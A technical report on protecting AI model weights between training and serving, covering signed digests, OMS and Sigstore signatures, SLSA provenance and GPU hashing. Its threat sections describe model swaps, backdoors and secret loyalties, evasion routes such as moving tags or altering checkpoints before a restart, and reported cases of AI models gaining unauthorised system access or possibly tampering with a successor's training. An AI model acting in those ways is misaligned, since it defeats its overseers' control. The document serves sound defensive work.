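# Provenance and approval controls for moving AI models from training into production

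## The path from final checkpoint to serving fleet, and who might abuse it

A large language model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model writes useful text or code, and from then on they determine what the model does. When training ends, the developer moves the weights from the training environment to the servers that answer users' requests, a step engineers call promotion. These servers, often spread over several data centres and cloud companies, make up the serving fleet.

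Provenance and approval controls are the procedures and software a developer uses to check that the model on the production servers is the one it trained, tested and agreed to release. Many of them come from ordinary software engineering, where companies have long had to defend against attackers who slip malicious code into a program after it is written and before it reaches the customer. The job is harder with model weights because reviewers can't read them. A reviewer can open a file of program code and see what a colleague changed, but a file of weights contains billions of numbers with no visible meaning.

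### From checkpoint to fleet

A hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters, or weights. At 2 bytes each, they take up 800 GB, which the developer stores in 160 files of 5 GB. For serving, the developer makes a 400 GB version that uses 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. This version runs on 1,000 servers, each with several AI chips, in the data centres of two cloud companies.

During training, software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. The path to the fleet starts when researchers compare the last few checkpoints and pick one for release, called the final checkpoint. In practice, they pick a location, a folder of 160 files. The first weak point on the path is that someone can replace those files without changing the folder's name.

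Next, a conversion program rewrites the weights for serving. It rearranges them so that each chip gets its share. In the example, it also rounds every number from 2 bytes to 1, so it reads 800 GB and writes 400 GB. The output files look so different from the input files that nobody can confirm, by comparing the two sets, that the program did only what it should.

Evaluation teams then test the model's abilities and try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. If they test the 800 GB original while the fleet serves the 400 GB version, they have evaluated a different model from the one people use.

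Someone with authority approves the release, through anything from a chat message to a signed decision about one exact set of files. A deployment system then copies the 400 GB into storage near the servers, once in each cloud. The developer now has at least four sets of files to look after: the original, the converted version and two cloud copies. Different administrators can write to each.

Finally, each node reads the files from nearby storage into its chips' memory and starts answering requests. In a full rollout, 1,000 nodes read 400 GB each, or 400 TB in total. Loading continues after launch because machines crash, restart and join the fleet for as long as the model is in service, and any of these loads could use the wrong files.

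Serving code, configuration files and the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation follow much the same route as its weights. Engineers call any of these files, or a set of them, an artifact.

Five terms recur at every step of the path.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does | 400 billion numbers in 160 files |
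| Digest | A short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file; any change to the file changes it | Someone changes one weight in file 37, and the digest of file 37 no longer matches the one on record |
| Signature | A value that only the holder of a secret key can compute, showing who vouched for a digest | The release team signs the digests of all 160 files; an engineer without the team's key cannot do the same for a substitute |
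| Provenance | A record of how an artifact came about, from which inputs and on which system | "The conversion service made these 400 GB from the final checkpoint, using version 12 of its program" |
| Attestation | A signed statement about an artifact, which it identifies by digest; provenance is one kind | "The files with this digest passed the safety tests on 3 March", signed by the safety team |

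Checking a file against a digest works only if you have a trustworthy copy of the correct digest. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded digest can avoid a mismatch. Signatures solve this problem, and developers can choose among several signature formats.

### What can go wrong, and how it differs from theft

Someone may alter the weights. For example, an administrator in the second cloud could overwrite the stored files with a version that has had extra training, and the nodes there would load it as they restart. Recomputing the digests exposes the change.

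The fleet may also load the wrong model, such as last month's checkpoint or a research variant without safety training. A mistyped path is enough to cause this. The files are intact and their digests match a genuine record, but the record is for a different model, so a check that looks only for damaged files won't catch the error.

An unapproved model may also go live if someone edits the nodes' configuration before the tests finish or without asking for approval. The files are intact and the nodes load the model that their configuration names, so only a comparison with the record of approvals reveals the problem.

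Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), use the term "model swap" for an attack in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. This attack can take any of the forms above. The attacker can alter the weights by overwriting the stored files, make the servers load the wrong model by redirecting them to another folder, or get an unapproved model into production by registering the poisoned version as a new release.

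Theft, unlike tampering, leaves the original weights unchanged, so users notice nothing and the fleet keeps serving the right model. Theft is a breach of confidentiality and tampering a breach of integrity, and a defence against one can be useless against the other. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes caps on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the company's model weights. Such caps slow theft because the files are so large. At a hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second, copying out the 800 GB of the invented model would take more than nine days. But a cap does not stop an employee who retrains a copy on the company's own machines and saves it over the original, because no data leaves.

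Behavioural tests alone cannot rule out a hidden change, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase or situation appears. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and the attacker will pick a trigger that they are unlikely to try.

### Who might do it

The most familiar attacker is an outsider who tricks an employee into giving up a password or login session and then has that employee's rights. If the employee can write to the storage in the second cloud, so can the outsider. Anthropic's 2025 list of attack routes includes both this kind of credential theft and privilege escalation, in which someone with limited legitimate access expands it step by step. The damage depends largely on how much a single account can do alone.

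A malicious employee doesn't need such tricks and knows which alarms exist. Banerjee and Aarne list foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as motives. They rate insider attacks on AI integrity as moderately likely, since the threat of prosecution deters some people. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and about junior engineers, who work directly on the training pipeline and attract less attention.

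Insider tampering has a precedent. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a model in one of its research projects. It said it had dismissed the intern in August, that the interference had not affected its commercial models or online services, and that rumours about thousands of chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage. The intern disrupted training rather than swapping a model in production, but the case shows that a junior insider can deliberately interfere with a model without the help of a foreign intelligence service.

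A compromised builder can damage models without any person touching the weights. A builder is the system that produces an artifact and issues its provenance, which for a model is the training or conversion pipeline. An attacker who plants a few lines in the conversion program, or in a software library it relies on, can affect every model that passes through afterwards, and the builder will sign the results with its genuine key. Anthropic's list also covers this under supply chain attacks, with compromised libraries and doctored development tools as examples.

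AI agents with engineering access are the newest potential abusers. Developers now let them write code, launch jobs and edit configuration, the same rights a malicious employee would abuse. An agent might follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads. It might also pursue a goal its developers never intended, and Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model that tampers with its successor's training. They judged that current models probably couldn't do this, but expected that models would be able to in the near future. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

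### The IAPS study of AI integrity

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and they divide attacks on it by purpose. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, which benchmarks usually reveal. In model subversion, the attacker makes the model serve their own interests.

The least worrying form of subversion is systematic political bias, because it shows up whenever evaluators ask about politics. A basic backdoor stays dormant until a trigger appears, and one has already reached production by accident. In an essay on the same subject, Banerjee recounts how xAI trained Grok 4 on X posts full of one researcher's jailbreak prompts, after which typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. The most serious form is a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model secretly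 schemes on someone's behalf in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. The study treats this as a danger of future models.

Most of the study concerns poisoned training data, which affects a model before its final checkpoint exists. The study gives direct tampering with weights a lower priority on the grounds that it is easy to spot, since zeroed weights are visible and random noise makes the model's error rate jump. It makes an exception for swapping in a carefully retrained substitute that scores as well as the original. The proposed remedy is to sign checkpoints and verify provenance at each stage. Banerjee adds that even crude tampering could go unnoticed if developers are moving too fast to run the checks that would reveal it.

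The study proposes four lines of defence. AI infrastructure security protects the systems that build and serve the model from tampering. Data auditing checks the training set for poisoned data. Model auditing examines the finished model's behaviour and internal workings. AI control starts from the assumption that the model may be compromised anyway, and relies on monitoring it and limiting what it can do.

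The two policy analysts judge all four areas "significantly underdeveloped", with AI control furthest behind. Infrastructure security poses hard engineering problems and slows down the people who work under it. On data auditing, they start from earlier research showing that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), could plant a backdoor. They calculate that to get that much past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker would need to submit about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. Model auditing struggles to find a backdoor among trillions of parameters, and they think tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to uncover one. This is their judgement and not an audit of any company's systems, but their reasons are specific enough for a developer to check against its own practice.

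Signatures, provenance and approvals belong to the infrastructure line. The authors want developers to regularly compare the models they serve with reference digests. Before a model enters production, they also want more than one person to approve it and an independent check to confirm that it matches the authorised checkpoint. They explain that digest comparisons work better after training than during it, because the weights change constantly during training and there is no stable digest to compare against until the developer settles on a final checkpoint.

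### How far the stated defences reach

Companies say publicly which attackers their security is meant to stop, and Anthropic has changed its list. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security half of the standard aimed to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Its scope excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and targeted state hacking.

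The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore excluded the employees best placed to alter a model. Anthropic had widened the exclusion that same month; previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the danger at issue, many people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, was more likely to come from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a fair argument for a standard about theft, but it does not address an insider who alters the weights without stealing them.

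Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, does address that insider, at a higher level of AI capability, where AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers at that point be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with maximal access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The case has to account for unauthorised modification of models. Anthropic expects this to require internal rules, backed by compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring strong enough to constrain employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

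This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. The company's own plan for the same threshold, listed separately in the policy, is more modest on protection against insiders. Anthropic promises research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and centralised records of critical development work, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by humans and AI systems. In its published roadmap, it aims to move toward such records by 1 January 2027, but the policy describes roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. A firmer promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold. In that case, it undertakes to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk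 is contained.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. By its own assessment, then, Anthropic has reached the stage at which a developer should be able to withstand its own chief executive, but its plans for that stage are still the shorter list in its own column.

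## Fixing the identity of the final checkpoint with digests and signatures

A folder's name stays the same when its files change, so the developer needs a name for the final checkpoint that depends on the checkpoint's contents. A signed digest provides one.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the files. The training job finishes writing, and the developer moves the 160 files to storage that blocks overwriting and deletion, even by administrators.
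2. Hash each file. A program reads the file from beginning to end and computes its digest. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest is 32 bytes long however big the file is.
3. Write a manifest, which is a list of every file's name and digest. It should include the small files the model needs, such as its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Hashing all these digests together gives one root digest, a short name for the whole model.
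4. Sign the manifest.
5. Store the signature in the model's folder, so that it travels with every copy.
6. Verify before each use. The software checks that the signature comes from the expected signer, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch fails the whole model.

If the developer signed each file separately instead of using a manifest, users could mix and match signed files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Someone could combine 159 files from this month's checkpoint with file 37 from last month's, and all 160 signatures would be valid for a model that nobody trained or tested. Packing everything into one huge file and signing that would avoid this, but a user who needed only part of the model would still have to read all of it to check the signature.

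*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication. In the running example, that gap could last days while the researchers compare the last few checkpoints. The training pipeline can close it by signing each candidate when it saves it. The researchers then identify their chosen checkpoint by its root digest instead of its folder. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights have no stable digest during training, but each candidate can still be signed because training no longer changes a saved checkpoint.

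### The OMS format and the tool that writes it

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a signature format for models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature stored in its own file, so developers can use it with any weight format without changing the weights. The file has three nested layers. The innermost is a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed claims about software, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the statement's four fields. An envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) wraps the statement, and a bundle in the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, wraps the envelope.

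| Layer | Field | Contents in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | `_type` | The version of the in-toto statement format |
| | `subject` | The model's name and its root digest |
| | `predicateType` | A label marking this as an OMS signature, version 1.0 |
| | `predicate` | The names and digests of the 160 weight files and the smaller files, and the hashing method |
| Envelope | Payload | The whole statement, encoded as text |
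| | Signature | The value computed from the statement with the secret key |
| Bundle | Verification material | A public key, a chain of certificates, or a Sigstore certificate with its log entry |

Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, describes the predicate as identifying the model's components, as in the table. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the same version, instead describes each file as a subject. A team that writes its own verifier should check a real signature to see which layout it uses.

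An engineer can sign a model with one command, `model_signing sign` followed by the path of the folder. The tool hashes the files, builds the manifest, signs it and writes a file called `model.sig`. Red Hat's engineers signed and verified a small IBM model, then deleted its configuration file. When they verified the model again, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* computes one SHA-256 digest per file by default. It can also split files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, which would give the running example 800 digests instead of 160. It skips Git's version-control files, and engineers can exclude other paths. Skipped files are unprotected, which is harmless for a readme, but nobody should skip the model's configuration. If the tool finds a symbolic link, a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, it stops with an error unless the engineer allows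 links. That default is sensible because the people who can change the linked file may not be the ones who control the folder.

Signing a model requires no configuration, but to verify it the user has to supply the public key, certificate or identity they are willing to accept. Anyone can sign a model, including an attacker, so a valid signature means little unless it comes from a signer the user has chosen to trust.

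### What a signature proves

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by an identified party. It distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this digest) from claims about provenance and claims about properties, such as a test score. A plain OMS signature is only an integrity claim. It shows that someone who controlled the key or identity vouched for exactly these bytes, and that the bytes haven't changed since.

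A valid signature does not show that the model is safe or that the signer was honest. If someone poisoned the training data, the signature on the resulting weights will still verify. It also does not show that the model is the current one or that anyone approved its release. An attacker who restores last month's files along with their signature will pass the check.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on fast verification, cites the ByteDance intern's sabotage as an attack made possible by a lack of such checks. The example fits poorly because, by the company's account, the intern interfered with training itself, and a signature on the final checkpoint would have covered whatever model that training produced.

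The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. But it wrongly claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because proof that a company released exactly these files could just as well help someone suing it.

### Choosing a key

OMS works with several kinds of key, and they differ in what they reveal and in what a thief needs.

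| Choice | What outsiders learn | What a thief must get | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a hardware module | Nothing, if the signature stays in-house | The ability to send requests to the module | Rare, important signatures |
| Company certificate | The name in the certificate, if they get the signature | The certificate's private key, or control of the authority that issues certificates | Published models |
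| Public Sigstore | The signer's identity, the time and a digest, from a public log | A login session or job token of an accepted signer | Open models |
| Private Sigstore | Nothing, if the log stays in-house | The same session or token, or control of the private service | Secret internal models |

A hardware security module stores a secret key and signs with it internally. An attacker who breaks into the surrounding servers can't copy the key but may be able to make the module sign things. The signing tool supports these modules through PKCS #11, the standard interface to them. Replacing a key is difficult because every verifier needs the new public key.

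Certificates ease that problem. A certificate authority, which can be a department of the company, signs a document that ties a public key to a name and an expiry date. Verifiers keep only the authority's root certificate, and the authority can issue new signing certificates as often as it likes. But verifiers need to get the root certificate by a safe route. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, customers download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, all from the company's NGC service. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three, and only customers who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

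Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. *We sign code now* (2022), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the steps. The software creates a key pair for a single signature and obtains a token, a short-lived proof of identity, from a login provider such as Google or GitHub. It sends the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, and proves that it holds the private key. Fulcio returns a certificate tying the public key to the login identity. The software then signs the file and publishes the signature and the file's hash in Rekor, a public log in which nobody can alter or remove old entries unnoticed. The certificate soon expires, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so people can still verify it years later.

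An insider with an accepted identity can produce a valid signature, but the log makes it visible. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. This is true only if someone monitors the log, and Sigstore advises signers to check it for unexpected uses of their identity.

Signing a secret model through the public log can expose information about it. A digest reveals nothing about the weights, but the log entries include names and times. If the pipeline signed every candidate checkpoint, a competitor could see when a training run was nearing its end. Anyone who later obtained a stolen copy could also use the digest to confirm that it was genuine. The developer can avoid this by running its own Fulcio and Rekor, which the signing tool supports. A private instance still gives every signature a specific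 identity and an expiring certificate but doesn't publish them, so it is the better choice for routine internal signing. A hardware module can hold the private authority's key. Because the company's own administrators run the private log, the developer has to guard it against them as well.

### Who signs, and how the signing service becomes the target

Sigstore can tie a certificate to a person or to a workload (an automated job). For the final checkpoint, it should be tied to the training job, because a person with signing rights, or an outsider who steals that person's login session, can sign any file from a laptop. A personal signature shows at most that the person vouched for the files, not where they came from.

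Sigstore identifies a job on GitHub's automation service by its repository, the workflow file that defines it and the branch it ran from. A verifier can therefore reject any signature that didn't come from the approved training workflow on the main branch. An engineer who wants to sign a substitute checkpoint must first change that workflow, where colleagues can review the change. Google Cloud's identity is less specific, containing only the name of a service account, so any job or person able to act as that account can sign. A developer that trains on its own cluster should give each kind of job a separate identity.

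This moves the risk to the pipeline and the signing service, since a compromised builder still signs with its genuine key. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders planted their code on the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and the company signed the infected product itself. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but it better illustrates the danger of a compromised builder. A service that signs whatever callers submit would also sign a poisoned model.

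The signing service should read the frozen files and compute the digests itself rather than accept them from the caller. It should take requests only from named jobs and check that the training system has a record of producing those files. Every request should go into a log that the service's administrators can't edit. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing forces attackers to compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that issues the certificates. That is true only if different people run the two systems.

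Certificates and clocks need protection too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) includes attacks on both in its threat model. A compromised certificate authority can issue a certificate in someone else's name, and a false time source can make an old signature look current.

### How long 800 GB takes

Almost all the work in signing a model is hashing, because the program has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi hashed GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model, sequentially on a processor. This took 26 seconds with the slowest hash function, or about 0.33 GB per second. At this rate, hashing the 800 GB in the running example would take about 40 minutes.

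Parallel hashing is much faster. In 2024 Sigstore reported that its signing tool took 2.1 seconds to sign Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, and 1.8 seconds to verify it. At that signing speed, 6.7 GB per second, the 800 GB would take about two minutes. This estimate extrapolates from a much smaller model and assumes storage that can deliver data that fast.

Suppose the developer then replaces file 37 because the original was corrupt. The signer rehashes 5 GB, which takes about 15 seconds at the slower rate and less than one second at the faster rate. One line of the manifest and the root digest change, so the manifest needs a new signature. The signer can reuse the other 159 digests only if the frozen storage has kept those files unchanged. A verifier without that assurance must rehash all 160 files.

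### Hashing on the GPU

Servers load weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. If the main processor hashes the weights first, they take a longer path to the GPU, and an attacker may be able to change them between the check and their use. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory.

An ordinary hash function works through a file in sequence, so Sentry cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes that thousands of threads can hash simultaneously. It can combine the resulting digests with a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root remains. It can also use a lattice hash, which adds the digests up. The sum would be the same in any order, so Sentry mixes each block's position into its digest so that an attacker can't rearrange blocks without changing the sum.

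Both methods make small updates cheap. The 800 GB model has about 98 million blocks, so a single Merkle tree over it has about 27 levels. When one block changes, the signer computes one new block digest and 27 digests on the way up to the root, instead of nearly 200 million. With a lattice hash the update is a single line, where h is the digest of a block and its position:

new total = old total − h(old block) + h(new block)

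Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs apply the tree across a model's whole history, reusing the digests of parts that a new version leaves unchanged. This helps when engineers fine-tune a few layers and freeze the rest, but ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight and leaves few digests to reuse. Reuse also requires trusting the stored digests, which Spoczynski and Melara note an attacker could target.

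Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on models from 270 MB to 8.6 GB, comparing a workstation GPU with a 64-core processor. Their best design, which hashes the weights in place in memory, was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor in most settings. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. For SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the gain was at most about 30 times on that GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. These gains are over sequential hashing. Sigstore's parallel timings are already about 20 times as fast as the 26-second case, though on different hardware, so a developer with many processor cores would gain less than the 269-fold figure suggests. The tests also didn't include models too large for one GPU.

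Sentry trusts the machine that runs the check, and when it signs a model it copies the private key into GPU memory. A developer who keeps the key in a hardware module would want to run only the hashing on the GPU.

Spoczynski and Melara's speed figures are inconsistent estimates. They say hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes, but their figure of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. They claim that hashing on the GPU closes the gap between check and use, but their example code leaves it open because it reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it. An attacker could swap the file between the two reads without being detected. Their strongest protection, in which the hardware attests that the check ran properly, depends on an Intel feature that they describe as still to come.

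### Common mistakes

Some teams will sign before the files are final. If an engineer then corrects the tokenizer, verification fails even though nobody has tampered with the files, and someone signs again to clear the error. After this happens a few times, staff treat a failed check as a nuisance and sign again by habit, so they could end up signing a file that an attacker has altered.

Another mistake is to refer to the model by a tag, a label such as "latest" that its owner can move from one version to another. The examples in *rh model signing*, the page for Red Hat's version of the tool, sign container images (packaged software) tagged "latest". NVIDIA's instructions identify a Llama model by the tag "bf16-tool-calling-fix". The signature still covers the contents, so an attacker can't substitute unsigned weights. But someone who can move the tag can point it at an older model with a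 genuine signature, and the check will pass. Approvals and configuration files should therefore contain the root digest, which Red Hat's tool prints with its `digest` command.

The easiest mistake is to skip verification. NVIDIA's serving software, NIM, automatically compares the files it downloads with built-in checksums, but customers have to check the signature themselves with separate commands. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) calls for a check when a model goes into a shared repository, when someone selects it for deployment and when it becomes an input to another model. The Coalition for Secure AI would add a check just before the weights are loaded from disk into memory, because someone could change the files after any earlier check.

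### Adoption by 2026

NVIDIA is the furthest along and has put an OMS signature on every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, using a company identity and its own login provider, but IBM's *Signature verification* describes this as an experimental feature that might change in incompatible ways. Red Hat offers its version of the tool as a technology preview. Even the original tool is labelled "alpha" on its package page, although its developers called version 1.0 their first stable release.

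The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OMS and describes three stages of adoption. An organisation first signs each model as a sealed package. It then links that signature to the signatures of the models and data that the new model came from. Finally, it adds signed, structured records of how it made the model and what properties the model has, so that software can check the records against company policy.

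NVIDIA and IBM sign models that other people download. Outsiders can check those signatures, and a missing or invalid one would embarrass the company. No outsider can check the signature on a secret model that a developer serves only from its own machines, so the checks happen only if the developer builds them into its own systems.

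## Recording how the model was produced

A signature on the final checkpoint shows which job or person signed the files, but not how the files were made. An engineer could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few hundred doctored examples, save it where the signing service expects the real output, and get a valid signature. To catch this, the developer also needs a record of the data, code and starting weights used to produce the files. The Coalition for Secure AI calls such a record a provenance claim and gives it a standard form: identity A attests that process P generated model X from inputs I.

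The best-known rules for these records are Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). They grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, a Google system that lets only authorised programs run on the company's production machines. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that Google built the system to prevent any single insider from making an unapproved change to code in production. Google published SLSA in 2021 and soon handed it to the OpenSSF.

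The current SLSA specification, version 1.2, has a Build track for the system that produces an artifact and a Source track for the code that goes into it. Older documents may mention "SLSA 4", a level from an earlier scale that combined build and source requirements. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements, and version 1.2 restored them as a separate track.

### The build levels

SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels, counting the absence of any controls as level 0.

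| Level | Requirement | What it stops | What still works for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | The build platform automatically records who built the artifact, by what process and from which main inputs | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code | Editing or forging the record, which may be unsigned |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates the record and signs it | Changes to the artifact after the build | Interfering with the build while it runs |
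| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other users of the platform or thieves with stolen credentials | Exploiting a flaw in the platform, or getting bad code into the source |

In the running example, level 1 could be a script that writes a text file next to the weights when training ends. An engineer could rewrite that file in a minute. At level 2 the training platform writes and signs the record, so forging it takes a deliberate attack. According to SLSA, the attack may be easy, but the risk of dismissal or prosecution should deter many employees. At level 3 forging the record requires exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most adversaries according to SLSA. Most existing platforms would need significant changes to reach that level.

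### Reviewing the code behind the model

The Source track matters because an isolated builder will still run malicious training code. SLSA's *Source* page sets four levels. At level 1, the team keeps its code in a version control system. Level 2 adds a permanent history and a tamper-resistant record of who changed what and when. At level 3, the system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches. If someone switches a rule off for a day, the rule's record of continuous enforcement restarts from zero. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

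Under the review rule, reviewers must approve the final version, so an engineer can't add unreviewed edits after approval. Approval also applies only to one repository and branch, so an engineer who moves reviewed code from an experimental branch to the release branch needs a new review.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so if an AI agent uploads a change to the training code, two people have to review it, whereas an engineer's own change needs only one other reviewer. An organisation may give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, provided no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories or update software libraries. An AI coding agent is a poor candidate for the exception because text it reads can change what it writes.

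The specification's list of labels for reporting a source level stops at level 3, so a team that wants software to check for two-person review has to define its own label.

### A provenance statement for the training run

Suppose the final stage of the running example is a fine-tuning job that trains a pretrained checkpoint further on conversations. Below is an illustrative provenance statement for that job in SLSA's format, with shortened digests and plain names in place of the web-style identifiers that a real statement would contain.

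```
_type: in-toto statement, version 1
subject:
  - name: example-400b-final
    digest: sha256 a41f...
predicateType: SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType: fine-tuning run, template 3
    externalParameters:
      repository: training-code
      ref: main
      config: finetune-400b.yaml
      dataset: assistant-mix-7
      startingCheckpoint: pretrain-final
    internalParameters:
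      cluster: release-cluster-1
      nodes: 256
    resolvedDependencies:
      - training-code:    gitCommit 7c2e...
      - trainer-container: sha256 19bd...
      - assistant-mix-7:  sha256 e083...
      - pretrain-final:   sha256 5d90...
  runDetails:
    builder:
      id: release training platform, isolated mode
    metadata:
      invocationId: run-2291
      startedOn: 2026-02-12T09:14:00Z
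      finishedOn: 2026-02-23T17:40:00Z
    byproducts:
      - training-log:     sha256 c7f1...
```

The outer layer of the provenance is an in-toto statement, as it is for model signatures, and its subject is the model's root digest. The signature and the provenance should use the same digest so that a checker can tell they refer to the same model.

The build definition describes the inputs to the run. The build type names the template that the platform followed, and anything that is the same in every run can be left implicit in it. External parameters are the choices made by whoever launched the job. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so whoever checks the statement must compare them with the expected values and should reject any unrecognised field. At level 3 they must be complete, meaning that an outside party has no other way to influence the run.

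This check is easier when there are fewer external parameters. In the example, the learning rate and batch size are in a configuration file in the code repository, so the commit digest covers them and code reviewers have seen them. If an engineer assembled the configuration on a laptop and sent it to the cluster, the platform couldn't confirm where the settings came from. SLSA recommends that the platform read the configuration directly from version control.

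Internal parameters are the platform's own settings. They help with debugging, and nobody has to verify them because the checker already trusts the platform.

The resolved dependencies link each name to fixed contents. Someone could change what "assistant-mix-7" refers to next week, but the digest e083 will always identify the same data. This field has a serious weakness for models because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at level 3. If the training code downloads another dataset during the run, an otherwise valid statement may omit it.

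The builder identity represents everything a checker has to trust, including the platform's hardware and the people who run it, and checkers use it to determine the SLSA level. A platform with a strict mode and a looser one therefore needs a separate builder identity for each mode, and should also use a separate signing identity for each. If researchers can log in to machines on the experimental cluster, its statements should never pass for ones from the release cluster. Checkers must also accept only specific pairs of signer and builder.

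The remaining fields give the run's number, its start and end times, and by-products such as logs that may help investigators later. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose also recording hashes of the random seeds, the optimiser settings, the type of accelerator (the specialised chip that does the training) and the driver versions.

### Where training differs from a software build

Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that producing and deploying an AI model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it", and that SLSA and the US government's Secure Software Development Framework largely transfer to AI. It argued that the two frameworks together would give every deployed system a chain of custody back to its developer, and said it was implementing both.

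Chaudhuri and colleagues start from the same comparison with software. They treat training as the build; the training framework, model code and datasets as the sources and dependencies; and the model as the finished package. They then list where the comparison fails, and most of these differences concern producing the model. Deploying a model is much like deploying other software, since both essentially consist of copying files and starting programs that read them.

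Software builds are usually short and cheap, so a developer who finds an error can start again. Training a large model can take weeks on thousands of chips. When machines fail during that time, the job restarts from its last saved checkpoint. One training run may therefore be a series of shorter runs, each with its own starting point.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes how an insider can exploit those restarts by altering a recently written checkpoint and then forcing the job to restart. The job loads the altered weights and continues normally, and the final model inherits the change. A statement that covers only the beginning and end of the run would not record the tampering.

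People also adjust training runs in progress. Training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a running job because a restart would be expensive. The data mix may also change during a run. The Coalition gives the example of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums, and warns that an attacker with access to the training system could raise the share of a source they had poisoned.

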